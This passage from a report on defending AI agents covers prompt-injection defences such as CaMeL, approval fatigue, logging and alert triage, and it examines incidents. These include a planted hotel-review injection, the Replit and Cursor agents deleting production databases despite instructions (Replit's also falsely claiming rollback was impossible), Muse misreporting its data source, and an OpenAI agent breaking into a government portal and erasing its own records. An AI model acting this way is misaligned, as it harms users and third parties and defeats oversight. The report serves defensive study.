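5. Before the message goes out, the interpreter calls a rule for that tool, a small function that sees the arguments and their labels and returns "allow" or "deny". Here the rule is that the recipient must be trusted. If the address is not on the user's list of known contacts, the software can ask the user.

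The labels are CaMeL's main addition to Willison's design. Without them, planted text in the email could make the reading model return the attacker's address, and a correct program would then send the reminder to the attacker. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal analysis, similarly finds that with two models and no labels, an injection can't add a tool call but can make the reading model copy private notes into a reply the program was already going to send.

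A program can also leak information through its decisions. If it contacts one website when an email mentions a merger and another when it doesn't, the choice of website reveals whether the email mentions a merger. In strict mode, CaMeL also labels values according to the decisions that led to them.

The protection works only if the labels are kept at every step. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested CaMeL against planted text that imitates trustworthy data instead of giving orders. In normal mode, 23.1 per cent of the attacks succeeded because the software dropped the label when the reading model extracted a value. In strict mode, none succeeded. This was a programming fault, not a flaw in the idea, but an operator building such a system could easily make the same mistake.

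Someone also has to write the rules and keep them up to date, which the CaMeL paper lists as a limitation. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, expect a company with hundreds of connected systems to end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules. They also note that CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted. If a colleague tricks the user into pasting in a harmful instruction, as happened in Anthropic's exercise with the cloud credentials, the planning model will write it into the program.

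### What it costs in completed tasks

CaMeL fails tasks mainly because many ordinary requests depend on information from untrusted text. Its default rule, according to Tallam and Miller, rejects any tool call whose arguments derive from untrusted data, and under that rule it completed 67 per cent of AgentDojo's tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) reran CaMeL through an adapter and completed only 29 of 97 tasks (30 per cent), although none of the 629 attacks succeeded. The adapter may explain part of the difference, and *SecureClaw* was comparing CaMeL with its own system. The 67 per cent figure is therefore probably a fairer measure of the design, while the lower figure suggests that CaMeL may complete fewer tasks when moved to another setting.

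Other systems are somewhat less strict so that agents can complete more tasks. Progent checks each tool call against fixed rules about tool names and arguments. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) quotes revised figures from Progent's developers. FIDES, from Microsoft, labels data for both secrecy and trustworthiness. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compared its rules with a set that applies to individual actions and arguments. All the figures in the table come from AgentDojo.

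| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 0% | 29.9% | *SecureClaw* |
| Progent | 3.8% | 60.8% | *SecureClaw* |
| SecureClaw | 0.6% | 60.8% | *SecureClaw* |
| Progent, developers' own test | 1.0% | 76.3% | *Where Agent Defenses Fail* |
| AgentDojo's built-in defence | 14.1% | 83.7% | *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* |
| FIDES rules | 0.6% | 33.2% | *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* |
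| Rules for individual arguments | 0.9% | 62.5% | *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* |

Only rows from the same source are comparable. Progent, for example, completed 76.3 per cent of tasks in its developers' test (against 79.4 per cent with no defence) but 60.8 per cent in the rerun. The last two rows are the most useful for designing rules, because they show that rules for individual arguments nearly doubled the number of completed tasks while attack rates stayed almost the same. An agent can usually quote a web page in a summary without harm, so a rule has to stop the page from supplying the payee for a payment but allow it to supply text for the summary.

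The attacks in this table were mostly the benchmark's standard ones, the kind against which Spotlighting looked secure. Design-level defences should hold up better because their rules don't depend on how a text is worded, but hardly anyone has tested this with a determined attacker. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes such a test, in which the attacker knows the rules and can try to forge labels or mislead the person who approves exceptions. It describes the outcome as unknown.

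Running two models is also slower and more expensive than running one. Tallam and Miller estimate that CaMeL roughly doubles the number of model calls, and that a task in which the reading model processes ten emails could take more than ten seconds. That delay would annoy someone chatting with a support agent, but a traveller waiting for a hotel booking would hardly notice it.

### Simpler patterns and later systems

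An operator can get part of this protection without labels or an interpreter. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs based on the principle that untrusted text, once an agent has read it, must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

The most restrictive design lets the model choose from a fixed list of actions and never shows it the results. This suits a customer service agent that links people to their last order, and it makes injection through the results impossible. But the agent can't use what it finds to decide what to do next, which rules out most of the tasks people want agents for. Another design fixes the list of tool calls before the agent reads anything. An assistant asked to email today's calendar to the boss would commit to reading the calendar and sending one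 email to the boss's address. Text planted in a calendar entry could then change what the email says but not who receives it.

Two designs separate reading from acting. One is Willison's pair of models. The other, map-reduce, has a separate model read each document and return a very limited answer, such as yes or no. CaMeL's program is a fifth design. The sixth removes text the agent no longer needs, for example by deleting a customer's message before the model writes its reply, so that instructions injected in the message can't affect it.

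Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees with current models, so they recommend building agents for particular applications and combining designs. For a booking assistant, they recommend either the design that uses a pair of models or the one that uses a program.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) extends CaMeL by checking the planning model's program before any tool runs. It translates the program into a diagram of every path the program could take, then uses standard verification software to test rules against all of them. This allows rules about the whole task, such as requiring security staff to approve before the agent disconnects a computer from the network. If the program breaks a rule, the planning model receives a description of the offending path and tries again. The check treats loops cautiously, so it may reject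 some safe programs.

### The planted review in a system that tracks data

Suppose the traveller from the earlier example, who wants a room under 200 a night, also asks the agent to tell the hotel about a late arrival. The rules below follow Nikolaou and colleagues' rules for messages and payments, and the rest of the example is invented.

The planning model receives only the request. Its program searches the booking site, has the reading model score the three cheapest hotels from their reviews, picks the best, finds the contact for late arrivals, sends the hotel the traveller's name, phone number and arrival time, and pays. The planted review, with its fake notice about confirming identity and its contact address, is still on the site.

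Even if the notice completely misleads the reading model while it scores the hotels, the model can't send a message, because it has no tools and can return only a number. The passport number is also safe, because no step in the program puts it into a message. The danger is that the reading model may return the attacker's address when it looks for the contact, because the program sends a message to whatever address the model returns.

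| Tool call | Where the values came from | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the reviews | Hotel numbers from the booking site | Reading is always allowed | Runs |
| Message the hotel | Address from a review; the rest from the traveller | The recipient must not come from text the public can write | Refused |
| Pay for the room | Payee and price from the site's own records | Neither the payee nor the amount may come from such text | Runs |

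The rule for messages therefore stops the attack, even though no component has detected that the review is malicious. The agent can then use the contact in the site's own record, or ask the traveller.

The payment runs only if the operator has written its rule carefully. In CaMeLoT, a value inherits the least trusted label of anything it derives from. The agent picked the hotel using scores based on reviews, so the payee would carry the reviews' label, and a strict rule would refuse every booking that took reviews into account. The operator could make an exception that lets the agent use the scores to choose among hotels the site returned, provided the payee and price come directly from the site. This exception makes the agent usable but also gives the review some influence over which hotel is booked.

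### What the review can still change

Within that exception, the planted review can still raise its own hotel's score. If the model reads all the reviews of all three hotels at once, the planted text can get 10 out of 10 for its hotel and low scores for the others. If the model instead reads each review separately, as in the map-reduce design, the planted text affects only the score for that review. Suppose the hotel has 20 honest reviews that average 7. One planted score of 10 raises the average to 150 ÷ 21, or about 7.1. An ordinary glowing review would do the same, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues observe about product reviews.

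The price is a better basis for the choice than the scores, because reviewers can't change it. The program can drop hotels below a minimum score and then take the cheapest one left. An attacker with many accounts could still get a bad hotel over that minimum with ordinary fake reviews.

If the agent's final answer summarizes the reviews, the planted text may also reach the traveller, as advice to ring a certain number. Tallam and Miller point out that CaMeL checks what goes into tools but not what the agent tells the user. The booking agent can avoid this by taking the hotel's name, dates and price from the site's records and leaving the reviews out of its answer.

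### Why research is harder to plan than booking

A hotel booking follows much the same steps every time, so the planning model can write them down in advance. But the economist's research agent can't know beforehand which of the ministry's pages has the figure, what the table looks like, or whether it will have to follow a footnote to an archive. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this a fundamental limitation of separating planning from reading, because for some tasks the planner can't choose the next step without seeing untrusted content.

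Databases pose the same problem in a milder form. For an agent that answers questions from SQL databases, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend that no model read the query results, since someone may have planted instructions in the data. The agent can still write one query and analyse the output with code, but it cannot judge whether the results answer the question, which is often the hard part of research.

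One compromise is to plan one step at a time, as FIDES does. It stores results in variables, like CaMeL, but the planner can adjust after each step. The planner can also receive limited answers from the reading model, such as whether a page contains a figure for 2024. Each answer gives a page planted by an attacker a little influence over which steps the planner chooses, though only among those it would consider. For research on the open web, it may be simpler to let the agent read and plan freely but keep private data away from it, as the earlier rule about combining permissions recommends.

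### Why these defences do little against drift

Marking and screening look for instructions in outside text, so they don't catch drift, which happens without such instructions. Training a model to rank instructions by source may even increase drift if, as suggested earlier, it makes the model take a service's rules less seriously.

The design-level defences trust the planner, which is where drift begins. Labels record where a value came from, and CaMeLoT treats any text that the planning model writes into its program as trusted. The agents that tried SQL injection on a university library wrote the attack themselves, so a rule based on those labels would probably have allowed it.

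Labels can help stop an agent from using a credential it wasn't given. An access key copied from a public log carries the log's label, so a rule that keys must come from the operator would block it. The network filter described earlier does the same thing more simply.

A fixed plan also prevents some drift. If the research agent has to commit to its queries before it contacts the ministry, it can't respond to a refusal by looking for another way in. This protection disappears if the software returns failures to the planner and asks for a new plan, because a drifting planner could use the new plan to get around the refusal. Research agents generally need to be able to replan in this way.

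In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) treat the agent itself as a possible attacker. Their system, TACIT, makes the agent write its actions as code in the Scala programming language. A compiler rejects any code that would pass classified data to an unauthorised destination or use access the agent doesn't have, whether the agent is following planted text or its own idea. They report no significant loss in task performance. But the compiler checks what kind of access a program uses, not whether a particular request is acceptable. An agent with permission to query a public statistics portal, like the agent that broke into Medicare's, could still send it a hostile query.

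## Asking a person first, and being able to undo

Some bad actions, such as booking the wrong hotel within budget or deleting the wrong records with a permitted command, break no access limit or data rule. To protect against these, the operator can have the agent's software hold an action until a person approves it, and can set up the systems so that someone can reverse the action afterwards. Reviewers' attention wears out quickly, so it is best to make as many actions as possible reversible and require approval only for the rest.

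### Sorting actions

Whether an action needs approval depends on whether anyone can undo it and whom it affects. The table sorts invented examples for the two running agents and an agent with access to a hotel's records.

| Kind of action | Example | Can someone undo it? | Who else it affects | Sensible default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Open the ministry's spending table | There is usually nothing to undo | The service's owner, through load | Run it, within request limits |
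| Reversible writing | Save notes in a folder that keeps old versions | Yes | Usually nobody | Run it and keep a record |
| Irreversible writing | Delete reservations that have no backup | No | Everyone who relies on them | Ask a person |
| Payment | Pay for a room | Sometimes, until a deadline | The payee | Ask a person |
| Publishing | Message a hotel or post a review | Not once someone has read it | The reader and anyone the text mentions | Ask a person, unless the text and recipient are fixed |

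An agent can do harm just by reading private data. In the Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026), Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto points out that a user can withdraw an agent's access to a credit card, but there is "no taking back" the transactions it has already read.

The same action can belong in different rows. Deleting a file can be undone if the system keeps old versions, and even saving a file is permanent if it overwrites the only copy. The software therefore has to sort each call by the tool, its arguments and the system it will reach, without relying on the model's description of the call.

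Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a harm scale that combines the two questions. A reversible change in the user's own workspace scores 0, deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and irreversible damage to a whole company, such as a leak of all its source code, scores 10. A single number works for a company grading damage to itself, but less well for a personal agent, whose mistakes may mostly harm a stranger.

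According to a blog post by Ou, this kind of sorting was already the dominant approach by early 2026, but each agent program had built its own version. An operator who uses several agents therefore can't assume that "ask before risky actions" means the same thing in all of them.

### Checking before, undoing after

With confirmation before commit, the software prepares an action, shows it to a person and carries it out only if the person approves. Each approval should cover one exact call. If a traveller approves a payment of 360 and the price rises to 380 before the agent pays, the software should ask again.

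A dry run reports what a command would do without doing it. "This would remove 12,000 reservations" is much easier to judge than the command itself, and software can block any command that would affect more than a set number of records. Some services don't offer dry runs, though, and the data may change between the dry run and the real run.

A database transaction groups changes so that the database keeps either all of them or none. Suppose an agent has to delete one duplicate reservation, but its command leaves out the reservation number:

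1. The software opens a transaction and runs the command.
2. The database reports 12,000 deleted rows. Other users can normally still see those rows, because the change isn't final.
3. The software expected one row, so it cancels the transaction and the database restores all 12,000.

The software has to control the commit, because an agent that can commit its own transaction can skip the human check. An open transaction may also block other users' changes, so it can't wait long for a person's approval. Rolling back undoes only the database changes, not an email the agent has already sent a guest about the cancellation.

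With soft deletion, the system hides a record and permanently removes it only after a waiting period, such as 30 days. This helps if someone notices a mistaken deletion in time and the agent has no permission to remove the record permanently before the period ends.

Backups protect against mistakes that nobody foresaw, as long as the agent's credentials can't reach them. They need a separate account and separate storage, and somebody should occasionally restore one to check that it works. A hotel with nightly backups can still lose a day's reservations, because each backup only includes data saved before it was made.

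For bookings, the equivalent is a refundable rate or a hold, which reserves a room for a short time without payment. Suppose a room costs 180 without a refund and 195 with one. The refundable rate wastes 15 if the booking is right and saves 180 if it is wrong, so it is worth paying for only if the agent books wrongly more than about 8 per cent of the time (15 ÷ 195). A hold is better for the traveller, but it takes the room off the market, and a thousand agents each holding three rooms while they compare prices would be a serious nuisance to a small booking site.

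An action also gets harder to undo as later actions build on it. In TechTarget, Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer who has written about automated incident response, describes agents that make one wrong decision and then make things worse by acting on it. An operator can limit this by having the software pause the agent after an error so that a person decides on the repair.

### Two deleted databases

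In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs code from plain-language requests. He had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025). Its directions were to "always show all proposed changes before implementing" (SFist, 2025). The agent deleted the production database despite these instructions and a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software.

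Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent "in development" had deleted production data. The agent was working on an unfinished application but could write to live records, so the freeze and the approval requirement existed only as text in its instructions.

The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns an application to an earlier saved state, would not work, but Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data anyway. The Stack notes that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes. Replit offered a refund, began separating development and production databases automatically, improved its rollback system and developed a planning-only mode in which the agent can't touch the live code. The separation is probably the most valuable change, since it works even when the agent ignores a freeze.

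The best-documented similar case of 2026 involved PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations and payments for car rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. Several reports date the database deletion to 25 April, but Crane's post that day puts it on the previous afternoon, and Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* also gives 24 April.

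The agent ran into a credential mismatch during a routine task in a staging environment. According to AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. Nobody had told it to delete anything, and it could have stopped to ask.

The agent used a token from a file unrelated to the task. According to a commentary on the site Bubbles, somebody had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could also delete production volumes. Railway's interface had no confirmation step, and Railway stored the backups on the same volume as the data, so one call deleted both in nine seconds.

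The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), and months of customer data initially seemed lost. On 27 April Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, and Tom's Hardware describes the restoration as apparently complete. Railway has also broadened its 48-hour delay on deletions, which suggests that the delay hadn't covered the way the agent deleted the data.

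Most of this account comes from Crane, who had reason to blame his suppliers. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* also describes a "written confession" in which the agent listed the safety rules it had broken. The list is weak evidence about why the agent acted, because a model will usually produce a plausible explanation when someone demands one. The facts about the token and the backups matter more, because under the same conditions any mistaken call, including one by a tired employee, would have been just as destructive.

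A confirmation in Cursor might not have saved the database, because Crane would have had to recognise that a volume in a staging task also held production data and its backups. A check at Railway would have been better, because Railway knew what the volume contained and its check would have applied to every program that held a token.

### How well people review

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask for approval by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Product data Anthropic published in August 2026 supports this. Users approved 97 per cent of permission prompts but rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude presented.

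Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers provides better evidence. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what for. Partway through a coding session, the experimenters replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

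The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer with a real database. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to replace most prompts with auto mode, a classifier that checks each tool call. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent. Willison accepts that this is better than constant prompts, but stresses that 11 per cent still got through.

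Human review on top of the classifier would have added little. People caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, about 5 per cent. But they saw every prompt, and they might catch more if they saw only a few.

Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety monitoring had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm.

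Prompts also lead people to switch off the protection. By June 2026, almost half of active users of the command-line version had written standing rules that allowed some commands without a prompt, and most of those rules permitted practically any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. An operator who adds prompts may therefore end up with less oversight.

Some teams instead ask a person to approve fewer actions. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a prototype at Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, in which a small model approved routine actions, about 90 per cent of the total, and sent sensitive ones to a person. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

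### Forty questions or two

Suppose a task takes 40 tool calls, 2 of them irreversible, and that 5 per cent of irreversible calls and 1 per cent of the others are bad. One reviewer sees all 40 calls and catches half the bad ones, while another sees only the 2 irreversible calls and catches 90 per cent of the bad ones among them. These numbers are invented, as are the reviewing times in the table, which covers 1,000 tasks.

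| | Reviewer who sees 40 calls | Reviewer who sees 2 calls |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 40,000 | 2,000 |
| Time, at 10 seconds or 2 minutes each | 111 hours | 67 hours |
| Bad irreversible actions that get through, out of 100 | 50 | 10 |
| Bad reversible actions that get through, out of 380 | 190 | 380 |

The second reviewer spends 12 times as long on each decision and still finishes sooner. This reviewer stops 40 more irreversible mistakes but lets 190 more reversible ones through. That is a good trade if an irreversible mistake does at least 4.75 times as much harm as a reversible one (190 ÷ 40), which seems likely if undoing is easy. If nobody ever checks the reversible actions, the mistakes stay in place and the trade may be a bad one.

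The advantage also depends on how well the software sorts the calls, because the second reviewer never sees an irreversible call that is mislabelled as reversible. At a catch rate of 90 per cent, that reviewer still does better as long as the software labels more than about 56 per cent of the irreversible calls correctly (0.5 ÷ 0.9). The errors won't be random, though. A deletion in a staging environment, like the one at PocketOS, is the sort of call that a simple rule would mislabel as reversible.

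The stipulated 90 per cent is the most doubtful number. None of the evidence above covers a reviewer who saw only two well-chosen questions, and Anthropic's testers caught only about 17 per cent even early in a session. If the second reviewer did no better, 83 of the 100 bad irreversible actions would get through, compared with 86 for a reviewer with the testers' average rate. Asking less often is therefore not enough. The question also has to include something the person can judge, such as what will change, who will notice and whether anyone can reverse it. The high rejection rate for plans suggests that people engage with such questions, although it doesn't show that they reject the right plans.

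### What "Always" covered

Users usually avoid repeated questions by granting a standing permission, such as the "Always" setting in the Muse keyboard sale mentioned earlier. The seller, Toronto technology reviewer Matt Robb, let Muse handle his Facebook Marketplace listings in September 2026. Muse agreed to the sale and an evening pickup at his address without asking him. According to *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (Constantin, 2026), the buyer arrived at about 9.15 p.m., received an automatic "Yep I'm here!" at 9.27 and left at 9.38. He gave Robb a negative rating, and Muse sent him an apology from Robb's account.

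The $600 price that the earlier account of this case took from Mint is almost certainly wrong. NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap* describes screenshots showing that Robb listed the keyboard for 15 Canadian dollars, and Lautier's *L'IA Muse de Meta envoie un parfait inconnu chez cet utilisateur* gives the accepted offer as 10. Robb also called it a lowball price, an unlikely description of $600 for a used keyboard.

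David Singleton, who works on Muse, wrote in Meta's first reply that in similar reports the company had "consistently learned that Muse was following direct instructions and correctly asked for permission". Robb disputed this. According to SMARTmania's Czech report *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu*, he then went through the logs with Meta's team and found that he had chosen "Allow Always" when Muse asked to send automatic messages to buyers. The message template contained the pickup address he had entered. Meta found no breach of its privacy rules, and Robb said the company had promised to make the prompt clearer.

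Both sides were partly right. Robb did give permission to send messages, but he still expected a say over their effects. A message can also accept a price, reveal an address or bring a stranger to the door, and a permission prompt about sending messages doesn't mention these effects. Another of Robb's listings looks more like drift. The Los Angeles Times reports that Muse seemed to offer a price $100 below the minimum he had set, and Meta acknowledged the error.

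Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (November 2026) states that purchases need approval every time, that users can choose how long other permissions last, and that "each yes covers only what you approved". That last promise would not have helped Robb, because he had approved exactly what happened. He was also selling, and the rule requiring approval every time mentions only purchases.

Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that users can limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period. Meta's executives also said that asking about every small action can lead people to approve reflexively, so some standing permissions are probably unavoidable. A better permission for Robb would have let Muse answer questions about the keyboard until Sunday and refuse offers below $15, but required it to ask him before agreeing to a sale or sending the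 address. He would have had to answer only one or two questions.

### When the description is wrong

A person who approves an action usually approves a description of it. If the model writes that description, a reasoning error or text planted by an attacker can affect both. In the earlier case of the planted hotel review, the booking agent might ask, "May I send the hotel your details to confirm the booking?" The traveller would probably say yes, and the agent would send the passport number to the attacker with the traveller's approval on record.

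Ordinary software can avoid much of this problem by building the confirmation from the tool call itself, so that it shows the real recipient and every item in the message, including the passport number. According to Meta's November page, Muse shows users exactly what it is about to do before it sends an email or buys something.

Even an exact display helps only a person who understands it. Anthropic reports that someone at the company asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control. A manager who saw only the role's name could easily have approved it. The classifier caught the mismatch because it compared the role's permissions with the request.

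A confirmation also can't reveal that the agent chose a correctly described action because of false information. If a planted review has led the agent to treat two cheaper hotels as closed, the traveller sees the correct name, date and price for the third and has no reason to object. The software could also show the other hotels' availability from the booking site's records, which a reviewer can't edit.

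Questioning the agent is a poor check on it. When Muse suggested an article idea that drew on technology columnist Jason Aten's private messages, he asked where the information had come from. According to Volný's *Metin agent Muse tvrdil, že viděl jen notifikace*, a Czech report, Muse replied that it had read notification banners on his screen. Singleton later acknowledged that Muse's answer was wrong. Aten denies that he ever gave Muse access to his messages, while Meta says that Muse can't read them unless the user enables two settings. Nobody has established how Muse got the information.

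Lemkin seems to have believed the Replit agent at first when it wrote that a rollback was impossible. If he had kept believing it, he could have lost recoverable data. After a mistake, the person in charge should check the service's own logs and recovery tools before relying on anything the agent has written about them.

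## Detecting departures, reporting them and answering for them

Access limits, data rules and approvals will not stop every departure, so someone has to notice the ones that get through, tell the owner of the affected system and answer for the result. All three went badly after the break-in at Australia's Medicare statistics portal in June 2026. The evidence was in OpenAI's logs for almost two months before anyone there found it, and the agency that ran the portal apparently noticed nothing until OpenAI wrote to it. By November the police had not opened an investigation.

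### What to log

An operator's log should record, for each run, the task in the user's words, the limits that applied, and every tool call with its time, destination, credential and result. *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Piper Alderman, advises businesses to keep records of their agents' consequential actions. Recording every call is better for finding departures, because the harmless calls before a break-in show how the agent got there.

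The software that carries out the agent's calls should write the log and store it where the agent's credentials don't give it access. Asymmetric Security reported that OpenAI's agents had erased records of what they did on other people's sites, and an agent that can edit its own log could erase that too. The log should identify each credential by a label, because a log that contains the keys themselves is another place to steal them from. One usage log exposed a key for the FBI's crime statistics.

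The text the agent read takes up the most space and may contain personal data, but without it nobody can tell drift from prompt injection afterwards. An operator who can't keep all of it could keep it only for runs that raised an alert, but a departure nobody spots for two months will then be hard to explain.

Owners of data services need to keep their logs for a long time too. Information Age reports that staff at Services Australia, the agency behind the Medicare portal, went through their own logs in September to check that the model had done only what OpenAI described. They could not have done this if the agency deleted its server logs after 60 days.

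### Signs of a departure

In this invented log, the economist's research agent has a task that only involves reading.

| Time | Tool call | Destination | Credential | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | Query for the medicine and year | Ministry's reporting page | None | Refused |
| 10:02:19 | The same query | Ministry's reporting page | None | Refused |
| 10:02:31 | Query with text where the year belongs | Ministry's reporting page | None | Server error |
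| 10:02:50 | Page request | An unfamiliar website | None | Page returned |
| 10:03:04 | Query for the medicine and year | Ministry's staff interface | A key the operator didn't issue | Figure returned |
| 10:03:20 | Create a file | Ministry's server | The same key | File created |

Most of these lines could be innocent on their own. Services refuse requests by mistake, models fill in forms badly, and research agents routinely visit unfamiliar websites. The order is more suspicious, because the agent changed its method right after two refusals. Each of the last two lines warrants an alert by itself, since the operator knows which keys it issued and a reading task doesn't require creating a file.

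Unfamiliar hosts are a much better sign for the booking agent, which should only need one booking site.

The invented episode takes 69 seconds. As at the US Department of Education, a person reading alerts would probably arrive too late, so the software should pause the run itself, here at the third line. OpenAI has added monitoring that lets staff stop training if a model misuses the internet, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). A stop that depends on staff can protect sites that later runs would have visited, but probably not the site that set off the alarm.

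The owner of the service sees the requests but not the task behind them. The strongest signs the owner can see are a web server starting a program it doesn't normally run and a new file in a folder that only staff updates should change. An alarm for new files might have caught the Medicare agent in June, when it created its test file. Services Australia has a round-the-clock security centre, but Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email.

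### Ninety-five real alerts and 9,999 false ones

Departures are rare, which makes them hard to find even with a good detector. As an invented example, suppose an operator's agents complete a million runs and 100 of those runs leave their scope. A detector that flags 95 per cent of the departures and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the ordinary runs would flag 95 departures and 9,999 ordinary runs. Fewer than 1 in 100 flagged runs would be a departure.

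| | Departure | Ordinary run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
| No alert | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Fewer than one alert in 100 is real (95 of 10,094, or 0.94 per cent). In general, the share of alerts that are real is *sp* ÷ (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of runs that are departures, *s* is the share of departures the detector catches and *f* is the share of ordinary runs it wrongly flags.

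When *p* is this small, the share of alerts that are real depends far more on false alarms than on missed departures. A detector that caught all 100 departures would raise that share only to 0.99 per cent. To make half the alerts real, the operator would have to cut false alarms from one in 100 ordinary runs to about one in 10,500.

At ten minutes each, the alerts would take one person about 1,680 hours, close to a working year. That person would read about 105 false alarms for every real one, and would probably soon pay as little attention as the testers who approved a dangerous command in Anthropic's experiment. So the operator needs to sort the alerts before anyone reads them:

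1. The software pauses each flagged run and suspends its credentials. For a lookup, this costs an innocent user a short wait. A booking agent should pause only before its next irreversible call, because stopping between the payment and the confirmation could leave the traveller without a room.
2. The software groups alerts that share a destination or a question. If one badly built website causes 3,000 of the false alarms, a person can dismiss them together.
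3. A slower check compares each remaining log with its task. If it keeps 90 per cent of the real alerts and 2 per cent of the false ones, about 86 real and 200 false alerts remain, which is roughly 48 hours of reading. The two checks will probably make some of the same mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller.
4. A person reads what is left, beginning with writes, borrowed credentials and non-public data. Failed attacks come next. Odd but permitted behaviour can wait.

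Once a person confirms a departure, the operator should search all runs that had the same question or visited the same site, including those that raised no alert. Departures tend to cluster, so this may find some of the five the detector missed.

OpenAI had to do this on a far larger scale. The review that found the Medicare break-in covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", Information Age reports. A 1 per cent false alarm rate would produce ten million false alarms per billion runs. In early October the company said that its models were helping to review about 50 petabytes of data, which cost more than US$500,000 a day. By then it had told over 100 organisations worldwide about incidents. A model that reads another model's logs may judge it too leniently, as the Hugging Face investigators warned.

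### From the break-in to the Prime Minister's office

The emails and text messages released to parliament give dates for what happened after the agent left the Medicare portal. All times are in eastern Australian time.

| Date | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5 a.m. | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
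| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | Staff find the email in a daily sweep | 84 |
| 14 September | Staff begin to test whether the flaw is real | 87 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw, tell the Australian Signals Directorate at 5.26 p.m. and take the portal offline at 6 p.m. | 88 |
| 19 September | The minister's team tells the Prime Minister's office | 92 |

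Many reports use the San Francisco date for the break-in, 18 June, which puts the email at 84 days instead of 83.

In the first 54 days, OpenAI's records of the model's actions were much better than its alarms. The company could later describe those actions down to one small test file, but nobody there seems to have known about them until the retrospective review.

The next 29 days are harder to excuse. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to those affected, and that it had learned it was better to inform them "even with partial information". During the delay, the portal stayed open to anyone else who found the same flaw. To switch it off, Services Australia needed to know only that the public reporting interface could run commands on the server. How much of this OpenAI understood on 12 August isn't public.

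OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, didn't mention the breach when he met Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles in early September. Kwon said that Altman didn't yet know about it, although others at OpenAI did, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*.

OpenAI then reported its own model's intrusion to an inbox that researchers and other members of the public normally use to report security problems. According to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*, a Russian report that cites ABC News, assistant minister Andrew Charlton said that such reports have to be timely, complete and sent to the right place, and that OpenAI's was none of these.

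Services Australia was quicker, but the email still waited more than a day in an inbox that staff check daily, probably because it didn't look urgent. An earlier national audit had rated the agency's arrangements for managing cyber incidents only "partly effective", CyberMaterial reports.

The "low" impact rating that staff gave the incident seems to have slowed the rest of the response. Managers planned to brief the minister's office at a regular catch-up. Australia's AI Safety Institute was told only on the ninth day, after the minister's office had asked whether anyone had informed the institute. The rating reflected the data lost but not the fact that an AI agent had broken into a government system, which other agencies with old portals had reason to want to know about.

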